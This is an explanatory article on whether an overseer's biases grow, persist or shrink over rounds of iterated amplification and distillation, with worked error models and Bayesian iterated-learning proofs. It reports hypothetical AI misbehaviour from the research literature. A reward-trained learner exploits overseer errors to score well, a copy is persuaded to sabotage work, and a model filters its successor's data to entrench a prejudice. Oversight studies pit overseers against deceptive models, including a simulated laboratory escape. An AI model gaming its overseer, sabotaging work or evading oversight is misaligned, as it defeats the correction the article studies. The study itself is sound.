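# Do an overseer's biases compound over repeated rounds of amplification and distillation?

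## What is iterated amplification and distillation, and where can a bias enter?

Iterated amplification and distillation is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that no single person can answer or check. In the amplification step, a person called the overseer works through a hard question with help from many copies of the current model. In the distillation step, engineers train a new model to produce the team's answer on its own. These two steps make one round, and the new model assists the overseer in the next. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI, under the name Iterated Amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

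The model that assists the overseer in each round learns from the overseer's answers in the previous one, so a biased overseer passes on the bias and then works with assistants that already have it. Over many rounds the bias might grow, stay the same or fade, and nobody has settled which. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) still count the proposal among the candidate methods for supervising AI systems that do safety research. But they object that such methods assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgment on every part of a problem.

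### Tasks beyond human scale

Training needs a signal that separates good output from bad. In Go, the rules supply it. For labelling photographs or driving well, a person can supply it by giving the right answer or by watching and judging. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei focused on the remaining tasks, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They describe these as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do the job nor take in enough of the material to judge whether a machine has done it well. The difficulty also arises in simpler tasks. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of human judges who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. AISI calls the general problem scalable oversight, which is the usual term.

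Amplification builds the training signal for a hard question out of easier questions, which a person can judge. This avoids two alternatives that have problems. One is to wait for the outcome, but a city that wants to learn from the long-term health of its transit system gets each new data point about ten years late. The other is to train on something measurable that usually goes along with what one wants, such as the satisfaction that users report, but a system that optimizes strongly for reported satisfaction may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

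### One round, and the next

Christiano and colleagues work through the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The overseer, H, receives the question Q, "Which design is better?" H first asks a subquestion, Q₁, about which design is more useful to riders, and a copy of the current model, X, returns an answer, A₁. H then asks a second copy to compare total costs and a third to look for risks in each design. The copies can run one after another, so H can use the first answer to shape the second question. After a set number of subquestions, k, H weighs the subanswers and writes a final answer, A. This team of one person and several copies is written Amplifyᴴ(X), and its work leaves the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

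Distillation uses only the question Q and the final answer A from that transcript, not the subquestions. The new model learns from many such pairs to predict A directly from Q. It may well reach the answer by a different method from H's, including shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. If training goes well, one call to the new model gives roughly the answer the whole team would have given.

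In round two H sits down again, perhaps with the same question. H asks for a comparison of total costs, as before. This time the copy that answers comes from a model that has learned from a team, and if the training questions included cost comparisons, that team had already split them into construction, maintenance and the disruption to the city while the work goes on. H does no more work than in round one, yet the final answer now rests on two layers of splitting. A third round adds a third layer. With Xₙ for the model after n rounds, the whole procedure is

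Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ)).

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the same scheme imitative amplification and describes it in different notation, as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M). H keeps the same role in every round, and only the assistants change.

The first model, X₀, answers at random, so H ignores its subanswers and the first team amounts to H working alone. The next model learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, the next model can still learn from the team.

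The 2018 implementation was more complicated than this account in two ways. First, it ran amplification and distillation continuously and in parallel instead of finishing one round before starting the next, so the target for X kept moving. Second, because no person can answer enough questions to train a model, a second model, H′, learned to predict H's moves (the next subquestion, the final answer) and stood in for H when the team produced training data. Any habits H has therefore reach X through H′. H′ had to keep learning too, because H's reactions depend on subanswers that change as X improves. In the experiments, a hand-written algorithm played the part of H; OpenAI put off using a person because of the complications.

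### The limit: a person consulting copies of themselves

An idealised version of the loop is older than the paper. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a note first posted in January 2016, imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is also recursive, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

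HCH is what the training loop would approach if every distillation were perfect. X₁ would then behave exactly like H working alone, X₂ like H consulting copies of H who work alone, and Xₙ like a tree of Hs n levels deep. The tree consists only of H's decisions about what to ask, what to answer and how to combine answers. If H habitually gives too little weight to people who travel at night, every copy does the same, and the trained model has that fault in full. Perfect distillation adds no faults of its own, so HCH is the right baseline for measuring what distillation adds. HCH doesn't guarantee sound judgment, however, because a tree of Hs may be more or less biased than H alone, depending on how errors combine between levels.

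These trees are enormous. A reader of the note asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could pass down ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion working days, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this is roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, and the reader pointed out that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

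Another objection to the note was that many different machines could satisfy its definition of HCH. One of them might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, and that machine would be a perfectly consistent HCH. In repeated training, it would be a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged. Christiano agreed that when the chain of questions never ends, H alone does not determine what HCH is, and that ruling out a bad solution would take work. If H always breaks a question into simpler ones and answers the simplest without help, the chain does end, and the ideal loop's result does not depend on the starting model. Otherwise, the starting model may determine where the loop settles.

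Because real learners are imperfect, Christiano defined a version of HCH for them. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The recursion therefore includes P's mistakes as well as the human's. Christiano was unsure whether such a system would keep reflecting the human's judgment.

### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose a design will cost $100 million, and H asks 25 copies of the model for an estimate. Each copy has a random error of about $10 million, high or low, independent of the others. These errors largely cancel, so the average of the 25 will typically miss by only $2 million. Now suppose that every copy also leaves out a $10 million item, because H never thought to include it and the model learned from H. The average then comes out near $90 million. Asking 100 copies reduces the random error in the average to about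 $1 million, but the average stays near $90 million. If the copies share a bias b and have independent errors of typical size σ, the average of N estimates is off by b plus a random part of typical size σ/√N, so adding copies reduces only the random part.

Christiano makes the same distinction in *Universality and security amplification*, using copies of himself as the example. He supposes that a copy might feel an irresistible destructive urge on one day in a million. A large group of copies can tolerate this, because two are very unlikely to feel the urge at the same time. But if a clever argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the work, it would persuade all ten copies in a group that heard it.

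Random and consistent errors therefore need different remedies. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK institute, treats the human as a source of answers that contain both kinds of error. Sampling more answers corrects for the random errors. Correcting for a consistent error requires different questions, ones the human doesn't get wrong. For the transit system, that might mean asking what comparable lines cost to run in their tenth year instead of asking for another forecast. However, the person who has to think of these better questions is the same person whose blind spot caused the error.

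Copies of one model have the same weights and training history, so much of what looks like a panel of opinions may be a single opinion sampled many times. Bowkis and colleagues point out that systems trained against the same reward model, a model that scores outputs during training, all inherit its systematic biases.

### Four ways in

A bias can enter through the first model. In 2018 that model answered at random, so it had no leaning to pass on. A developer building the loop now would almost certainly start from a pretrained language model, which already has many leanings. If that model overrates rail against buses, and H cannot check a ridership forecast, the preference enters H's first answers and then the next model. The original preference enters only once if developers continue from the last round's weights, but it enters every round if they restart from the same base model.

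The overseer, H, is the second place where bias can enter, and this can happen in every round. H chooses the subquestions and judges the answers. If H never asks about the journey from the station to the front door, the models trained on H's work will never see the question raised. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, says that human evaluators' biases can turn into systematic errors in oversight schemes of this general kind. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. In later rounds, the assistants can also influence H's judgment. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an early critique, points out that an overseer of very capable assistants has to rely on them for summaries and predictions, and that the wording of a summary can change a decision. If the assistants share a bias and can sway H, they can skew H's decisions without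 conspiring.

Combining the answers can also go wrong, even when every subanswer is right. Deciding how much extra cost a faster journey is worth takes a value judgment, and Christiano and colleagues meant the model to learn such judgments from the way H combines answers. If H's weights are skewed, the model will learn them just as readily. Overseers can also miss correlations between answers. If the answers on usefulness, running costs and risk all rest on one ridership forecast, an overseer who counts them as three independent reasons to build will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no good way of recombining correlated judgments like these. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes a group that asks what the user wants, writes down an answer, and then asks which behaviour is best by that answer. Each step looks innocuous,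 but the group ends up pursuing a description of the user's values instead of cooperating with the user.

Finally, bias can enter through the learner. Distillation uses a finite set of examples, and the new model relies on its own defaults for questions they don't cover. The designer must choose training questions that cover every subquestion H might later ask; if few of them concern rural routes, the learner's defaults will show in its answers about rural routes. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* grants that distillation may introduce small errors but otherwise accepts it, treating its success as an empirical matter. That seems fair for a learner that imitates the overseer, but it understates the risk for one trained to maximise reward, which Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to need. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*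 compares that situation to a student whose tests come from a less intelligent teacher. A model that can predict the gap between the overseer's score, R, and an answer's true quality, R*, can learn to give wrong answers that score well. An imitator repeats the overseer's mistakes about as often as the overseer makes them, but a learner trained to maximise reward may favour answers that trigger those mistakes.

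### Growth, persistence or correction

The gain of a round is the factor by which it multiplies an existing bias. The bias grows if the gain is above 1, stays the same if it is 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

A bias could grow over repeated rounds. OpenAI warned in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that AI help with evaluation could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant, and Christiano allowed for such growth in *Prize for probable problems*, a call for objections to the scheme. Quintin Pope and two co-workers expected it in a model that edits its successor's training data and drops as "factually implausible" the texts that contradict a prejudice it already has. A bias could also persist, as in the pessimistic case in Anthropic's account of strong models trained by weaker overseers, where the strong model simply learns to imitate the overseer's mistakes. Anthropic also describes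 a hopeful case in the same document, called recursive oversight, in which assistants trained on a flawed signal help people construct a better one and the process repeats. Christiano hoped for correction too, according to a commenter on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. The commenter explained that a disposition to be helpful and keep the user in control would pass from the overseer to each new model and correct its own errors along the way, provided that the overseer had it to begin with.

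## When do errors grow from round to round, and when do they shrink?

Paul Christiano pointed out in October 2016 that repeating the loop can make a model less reliable even when each decision looks dependable. Suppose that H's team makes ten decisions to answer a question, that a copy of the model fails on each one 1% of the time, and that one failure spoils the answer. The team succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so it fails about 9.6% of the time. A new model that imitates the team perfectly also fails 9.6% of the time. A second team making ten decisions with that model fails 63% of the time, and a third team, built the same way, fails almost always.

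In Christiano's model, each copy has a small probability ε of turning against the user, and otherwise behaves well on every question. He called the step that builds a more able team *capability amplification*, and proposed pairing it with *reliability amplification*, a procedure that makes failures rarer but reduces ability somewhat.

The 9.6% figure assumes that the copies fail independently. If all ten failed on the same 1% of questions, the team would fail only 1% of the time. Shared errors therefore do less harm than independent ones in a chain of decisions, but more harm in voting, which was Christiano's remedy.

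### Three agents and a vote

In Christiano's procedure, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for as many proposals as they like, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. The procedure fails when at least two of the three agents are bad. If each agent is independently bad with probability ε, the procedure fails with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3ε² when ε is small. An error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

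This is the best case. Exactly one agent is bad with probability of about 3ε, and the result then depends on whether the two good agents can recognise a good proposal. If they can't, the choice is random and the bad proposal wins a third of the time. The overall error rate is then back to about ε, so the vote doesn't help. If the bad proposal wins only a tenth of these split votes, the error rate is about 0.3ε. Any better-than-chance ability to recognise good answers reduces the error rate somewhat.

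Open-ended questions make recognition harder because they may have many good answers. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks at random. If the agents with good answers cannot agree, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Long plans raise a similar difficulty. Three agents may start with three different plans, and once they vote for one, the group depends on the agent who proposed it unless the others can take it over. The agents must also be roughly equal in ability, because one bad agent that is much cleverer than the two good ones can sway the outcome.

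Arguing and voting use up time that the agents could have spent on the question, so reliability costs some capability. Suppose that building a team multiplies the error rate by R′ and adds Δ′ of capability, while a vote divides the error rate by R and costs Δ. Christiano's condition for getting ahead on both counts is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

A team must add more capability than voting removes in restoring the reliability the team lost. If the team multiplies the error rate by 10 and each vote divides it by 3, restoring the original rate takes about 2.1 votes, because 3 to the power 2.1 is about 10. The team must then add more than 2.1 times the capability that one vote removes. Christiano thought this condition plausible but "not a sure thing". It becomes easier to meet as errors become rarer, if voting works as well as it can, because a vote then divides an error rate of 1% by about 33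 and an error rate of 0.1% by about 330.

Whether errors grow also depends on where the vote takes place. For the team that makes ten decisions, if three complete teams vote on the final answer, an error rate of 1% per decision becomes 2.6% after one round and 13% after two. If agents vote on each decision before the team combines them, the same 1% falls to 0.3% after one round. Under these assumptions, the starting error rate must be below about 0.35% for errors to shrink from round to round when teams vote on the final answer, and below about 3.5% when agents vote on each decision.

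Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put the fine-grained version to work. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a single move, and the system accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. It finished the puzzle without an error. If the right move has probability p and competes with one wrong move, it wins a vote with required margin k with probability

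1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a margin of three, about one decision in a billion is wrong. But voting helps only on moves where the model is right more than half the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of votes with a margin of three, and a larger margin makes it lose more often.

In two independent runs on 10,000 sampled moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong both times, so its errors were close to independent. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, and the team had to discard overlong and badly formatted answers because errors in those tended to occur together. The experiment tested amplification but not distillation, since nobody trained a new model on the output. The prompt also supplied the strategy, so every move had one right answer and no step required judgment.

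### When most copies make the same mistake

An overseer's bias affects some questions more than others. It may make no difference on most questions and mislead nearly every copy on a few. Suppose the city asks whether the rail design will stay within budget, and each copy wrongly answers yes with probability 0.60, because H tends to forget maintenance. The three-way vote is then wrong with probability 3(0.60)² − 2(0.60)³ = 0.648. A model that distills the vote perfectly has the same error rate, and further rounds raise it to 0.716 and 0.803. After five rounds it is 0.97. If the copies start with an error rate of 0.40, the same procedure lowers it to 0.352, 0.284 and 0.197. Repeated voting makes the answer that most copies already favour more common, whether or not it is right.

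Average accuracy can rise at first even while errors grow on some questions. Imagine that each copy errs 5% of the time on 90% of questions and 60% of the time on the other 10%. The average error rate starts at 10.5%, and one round of voting and perfect distillation lowers it to 7.1%. The next two rounds bring it to 7.2% and 8.0%, and it ends up at 10%, when the model always gets the harder questions wrong and the rest right. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) describes a similar pattern when a system adds more voters instead of more rounds. Extra calls help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, so accuracy on a task that mixes them can rise and then fall.

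A developer can test for this before relying on votes. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, considers yes-or-no questions and compares two models that are both right 80% of the time. One has an 80% chance of being right on every question, and a majority vote over three answers raises its accuracy to 89.6%. The other is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so voting doesn't change its score. Asking each question twice distinguishes these cases. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers, a three-answer vote is certain to raise average accuracy. But the test needs questions with known answers, which an overseer doesn't have for the tasks that amplification is meant to reach, and it doesn't identify which individual questions the vote makes worse.

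Readers raised this objection in the comments on Christiano's post. One wrote that if an agent is very likely to fail on certain questions, the scheme amplifies those failures. Another asked whether the procedure relies on independence, since three identical agents cannot usefully correct one another. Both were right, and Christiano had in effect conceded the point by defining an agent as well-behaved only if it behaves well on every input. That assumption excludes the errors that matter most for an overseer's bias. It may also be harder to satisfy with models than with people, since Bowkis and colleagues suspect that AI outputs are more correlated than human work.

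When the vote supplies the training signal, the pull towards the popular answer can become permanent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer becomes the label and then gains more votes. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that none of the 1,792 questions that had settled on an answer later switched to another.

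### Removing a weakness instead of outvoting it

Christiano replied that shared errors need a separate procedure, which he called *security amplification*. It aims to make it harder to find an input on which the agent behaves badly. He measured security by how hard such an input is to find because a weakness that almost never comes up by chance can still do damage once a strong optimiser searches for it.

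He had meta-execution in mind, a method in which no copy of the agent sees the whole input. His simplest example is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, separate copies each look at one word and answer questions about it, and other copies work out the meaning of the sentence from those answers. The system can then understand the sentence without any copy having read the phrase. To exploit the weakness, an attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves.

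Splitting can help with an ordinary bias for a simpler reason. Suppose the budget question breaks into three parts, covering construction, maintenance and disruption, and the copies get each part wrong only 10% of the time. If the errors are independent and one wrong part spoils the answer, the combined answer is wrong 27% of the time instead of 60%. The error rate is then below one half, where voting starts to help. But the improvement depends on H including maintenance in the list of parts.

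Persuasive arguments are harder to deal with than magic phrases, because some copy eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano hoped that copies could examine an abstract description of the reasoning instead of being exposed to it directly. But he saw that an argument might convince the agent, that a description of how the agent was convinced might also convince it, and so on at every level. Such an argument would be a fixed point, and no number of rounds would remove it. Some human judgments also rest on an intuition that the person cannot break down further.

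Christiano later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. Even if security amplification succeeded, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those introduced by the learning process, such as a bias that enters during distillation.

### A simple model of the gain

A one-line recurrence shows how much depends on the size of the gain. It is an illustration, not a description of any real training run:

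next bias = g × current bias + c.

Here g is the gain and c is the new bias that each round adds. In this example, the bias is the number of percentage points by which the model underestimates the cost of rail. It starts at zero, and each round adds one point.

| Gain | After 3 rounds | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
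| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | settles at 10 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | grows by 1 a round |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 | grows ever faster |

When g is below 1, the bias approaches a fixed point at c/(1 − g), whatever its starting level. A strong prejudice in the first model then matters less than a small mistake that recurs every round. When g is 1, the original bias survives in full and each round adds to it. After three rounds, the biases produced by gains of 0.9 and 1.2 still differ by less than one point, so an experiment that stops there could easily miss the difference between a bias that will level off and one that will not. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) uses a similar recursion in a formal proof. It bounds a model's bias by the bias in its training data, and bounds that in turn by the data from the round before.

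The gain depends partly on how H uses the assistants. Suppose that H's final estimate is a weighted average, with weight w on the copies' estimate and 1 − w on evidence that H gathers independently. Then the gain is w. If H's own evidence has a bias h, and distillation adds d points each round, the recurrence becomes

next bias = w × current bias + (1 − w)h + d,

and its fixed point is h + d/(1 − w). The overseer's bias comes through at its original size, neither magnified nor reduced, however much H relies on the assistants. But that reliance multiplies the learner's contribution. If H gives the copies 90% of the weight, one point of distillation bias per round ends up as ten points. If H has no independent evidence, w is 1 and nothing stops the accumulation.

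A gain above 1 requires something that strengthens the bias, such as an overseer who counts one ridership forecast three times. Suppose three copies of the model each give a 60% chance that rail is the better design, all based on that forecast. If H starts from even odds and multiplies the copies' odds (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375), H arrives at 77% instead of 60%. The next model learns to output 77%, and when H combines the answers of three copies of it in the same way, H arrives at 97%. Each round triples the logarithm of the odds, so the gain is 3.

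The three-way vote also has a gain above 1 when the error rate is near one half, where each round multiplies the distance from one half by about 1.5. The effect weakens closer to 0 or 1 because the error rate has little room left to move. A single value of g is therefore a linear approximation, and a real bias might grow quickly at first and then level off at an error rate of 1.

Which of H's errors enter the sum depends on the learner. Christiano noted in 2016 that a learner trained on rewards has some protection against random failures, because an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward by only about 0.01, so very bad actions still look bad. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how far this protection extends. They took a small language model's answers to mathematics problems, deliberately mislabelled some as right or wrong, and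 computed the direction in which training would push the model. They then compared it with the direction that correct labels give, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

Flipping 20% of the labels at random gave a score of 1.011, which is indistinguishable from 1 given the error of the estimate. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, lowered the score to 0.287. At 31%, flipping by this rule pushed training away from the correct direction, with a score of −0.129. An overseer who is wrong on a fifth of all answers can therefore be nearly harmless or quite damaging, depending on whether the errors are random or systematic. This experiment covers a single training update, so it shows how errors might affect one round but not what happens over several.

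As a rule of thumb for longer runs, Wilson and colleagues say that over T training steps, errors in unrelated directions add up in proportion to √T and errors in the same direction in proportion to T. If each step added one unit of error, the totals after 100 steps would be 10 units and 100 units. Similarly, when g is 1, a c that changes sign at random from round to round does much less harm than one that keeps the same sign.

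### Few large rounds or many small ones

Distilling only once would give a developer fewer chances to introduce a bias, but it takes too many calls for deep questions. H would work with a very large team, and the developer would then train a single model on the result. If every member of the team asks ten subquestions and the splitting goes six levels deep, each training answer takes about 1.1 million calls. Distilling after every level reduces this to ten calls per training answer in each of six rounds, but creates six chances to introduce a bias.

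Another advantage of small rounds is that a learner may copy a slightly stronger or weaker system more successfully than a very different one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) offers some evidence from chess puzzles, in experiments where a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. Going through models of intermediate size gave substantially better results than a single jump, especially for the largest students, though the paper concludes that this simple method will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports a less encouraging result. A chain from a weak teacher through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini gave the last model some protection, but still passed on too much of the teacher's error. Neither chain can show how amplification would change the result, because both use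 only distillation, with no overseer working with the intermediate models to produce better answers.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculate the best number of steps for a related problem. A trusted model must catch a stronger model that is trying to deceive it. If it succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They rate both sides on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step makes each contest easier for the overseer, but also adds another contest it can lose.

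In one worked case of Engels and colleagues' formula, the final model is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the overseer leads the game by 700 points when both sides are equally able. With a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and has a 15% chance of success. The chance rises to 58% with two steps and peaks at 76% with six, then falls to 63% with 20. When the deceiver has the advantage at equal ability, extra steps only lower the chance of success. Engels and colleagues also fitted the formula to four games that language models played. For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory, 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses would get 50%.

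Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or fade, and an overseer's bias creates such dependence. The formula also counts only success and failure, but a bias can pass through every round without causing an obvious failure.

How much bias extra rounds add therefore depends on the gain. In the recurrence, going from ten rounds to twenty leaves the bias at 2 points if the gain is 0.5, but raises it from 26 points to 187 if the gain is 1.2. A developer who knows that the gain is well below 1 can use many small rounds to make distillation easier and add almost no bias. Without that knowledge, a developer has a reason to use fewer rounds, even though each one is then harder to distill.

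## Why do chains of Bayesian learners end up at their own prior?

For one idealised kind of learner, we can calculate both the gain and the fixed point exactly. Each learner in a chain sees only what the previous learner produced, and draws conclusions from it by the rules of probability. Researchers call this iterated learning, and use it to study how a language changes as each generation learns it from the last. In terms of the AI proposal, it is distillation repeated without amplification, because no overseer steps in between learners.

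### Bayes' rule and the chain

A learner has several hypotheses about how some data arose. Before seeing the data d, the learner gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h), called the prior. After seeing them, the learner has a revised probability, called the posterior, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d | h) is the chance of seeing these data if h is true, and P(d) is the average of that chance over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) interpret the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. Anything that makes a hypothesis hard to learn, including past experience or a poor memory, lowers its prior, so a learner can have a prior without holding any opinion.

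Suppose a learner wants to know whether rail or buses usually cost less to run, and gives a probability of 0.6 to rail and 0.4 to buses. The learner sees one cost comparison from one city, and such comparisons point the wrong way 10% of the time. If the comparison favours buses, the probability that rail is cheaper falls to (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 0.14. If it favours rail, the probability rises to 0.93.

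The learner now settles on one hypothesis and writes a comparison for the next learner, again with a 10% chance of pointing the wrong way. The second learner starts from the same prior, sees only that comparison, settles on a hypothesis and writes a comparison for a third. In the simplest version, the learners *sample* from the posterior, so a learner who gives rail a probability of 0.14 settles on rail 14% of the time. Psychologists often find that people choose in roughly this way, and call it probability matching.

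### The proof

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem applies to learners who each pick a hypothesis by sampling from their posterior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

To see why, imagine that one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior, so that the learner holds each h with probability P(h). The data this learner produces then have an overall probability of Σ P(d | h) P(h), summed over the hypotheses, which is the same P(d) that appears in Bayes' rule. The next learner settles on a hypothesis h′ with probability

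Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = Σ [P(d | h′) P(h′) / P(d)] P(d) = P(h′) Σ P(d | h′) = P(h′),

where the sums now run over all possible data. P(d) cancels, and the last sum equals 1 because some data set must occur. The next learner's hypothesis therefore follows the prior too, as does every later one. Mathematicians call such a distribution stationary, and it is a fixed point in the sense used for biases above.

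The chain also has to reach the prior from other starting points. Each learner's hypothesis depends only on the previous learner's, so the sequence is a Markov chain. A Markov chain with finitely many states approaches a single stationary distribution from any start if it can get from every state to every other and does not cycle through them in a fixed order. Griffiths and Kalish (2005) published the first version of this argument in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*. Statisticians had already used the same process for decades to sample from complicated distributions, without thinking of it as learning. In this technique, called Gibbs sampling, they alternate between drawing hypotheses given data and data given hypotheses.

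Intuitively, the first data enter the chain only once, while the prior acts at every step. The comparison the first learner sees affects the second learner through the first learner's choice, and the third through the second's, with some information lost each time. The prior pulls in the same direction in every generation, and only a distribution that already matches it stays unchanged.

### Two hypotheses, one observation at a time

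If the chain starts with a learner convinced that buses are cheaper, the hypothesis with the lower prior, that learner's comparison favours buses 90% of the time and rail 10% of the time. The next learner therefore settles on rail with probability 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.22. The probability of settling on rail rises to 0.54 after five generations and 0.59 after ten. If the chain starts with a learner convinced of rail, the probability falls toward the same level, from 0.85 after one generation to 0.64 after five.

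Learners in any single chain keep switching between the two hypotheses. A run of learners who favour rail lasts about seven generations on average, against four or five for a run who favour buses. The share of time the chain spends on each hypothesis does converge, as does the share of many parallel chains that favour rail at a given moment. Griffiths and Kalish also extended the result to a very large population in which everyone learns from a randomly chosen member. In that population, the share of people who hold each hypothesis approaches the prior.

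If buses really are cheaper, the chain gradually loses this information. Every learner reasons correctly from the evidence available, and none introduces an error beyond the stated 10%. Yet the chain ends up favouring rail three times in five, because by then its data contain no information about real transit systems.

Besides sampling, the theorem needs four conditions. All the learners must share one prior. They must know how the data are generated, including how often comparisons point the wrong way. No outside information may enter after the start. Finally, the chain must be able to reach every hypothesis. This last condition would fail if comparisons never pointed the wrong way, because every learner in the example would copy the one before, and a chain that began with buses would stay with buses forever.

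Mild violations need not change the result much. If the learners assume a 10% error rate when comparisons mislead 30% of the time, the chain settles at 0.55 for rail instead of 0.60. If they assume 30% when the true rate is 10%, they rely too much on the prior, and the chain settles at 0.62. Outside information and learners with different priors can make a larger difference.

### More data slow the chain without changing where it ends

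The proof doesn't depend on how much data each learner sees. But more data slows convergence to the prior, because it makes each learner more likely to adopt the previous learner's hypothesis. The table gives the probability that a learner favours rail when the chain starts from a learner who favours buses.

| Comparisons per generation | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
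|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

With ten comparisons per generation, the chain takes about 330 generations to get halfway to its end point. Anyone who watched only the first twenty would wrongly conclude that the learners preserve what they inherit.

Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in simulations with 260 artificial languages, each of which assigned one of four signals to each of four meanings. Four of the languages were compositional, so parts of the signal stood for parts of the meaning. The rest paired signals and meanings arbitrarily. Each language appeared about as often as its prior probability implied, whether learners saw one, three or ten examples. With ten examples, however, a single language could last for hundreds of generations.

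For learners who estimate a quantity, the speed has a simple formula. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, consider a chain in which every learner sees m noisy measurements from the previous learner and estimates their mean. Both the noise and the prior follow bell curves, with variances σ² and σ₀². On average, whatever distance separates the current estimate from the centre of the prior shrinks in each generation by the factor

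c = m / (m + σ²/σ₀²).

The prior therefore carries as much weight as σ²/σ₀² extra measurements. Suppose this is four measurements and each learner sees 36, so c is 0.9. If rail really costs $100 million and the learners' prior centres on $90 million, the chain's average shortfall in millions of dollars matches the bias in the simple recurrence with a gain of 0.9 and one new point of bias per round. It settles at $10 million. In a learner chain, though, the gain and the new bias both depend on how much weight each learner gives its prior. Giving each learner 360 measurements raises the gain to 0.989 but cuts the new bias from $1 million per generation to about $0.11 million, so the shortfall still settles at $10 million, although it takes 63 generations instead of seven to get halfway there.

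Chains also take longer to reach the prior when learners have more to learn. *Convergence Bounds for Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Rafferty, 2009) proves that, for languages that differ in n yes-or-no features, the number of generations needed grows no faster than n log n. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies this bound by about 300.

### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

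A learner who always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, instead of sampling, has the best possible chance of matching the previous learner. But whether a chain of such learners preserves more of what it inherits than a chain of samplers depends on the noise.

If comparisons mislead 10% of the time, one comparison favouring buses leaves rail with a posterior of 0.14, so the learner picks buses. One favouring rail makes it pick rail. The prior never changes the choice, so the learner always picks the option that the latest comparison favours. Because errors switch the choice from rail to buses as often as from buses to rail, the chain settles at 50/50, as it would with a prior of 0.51 or 0.89.

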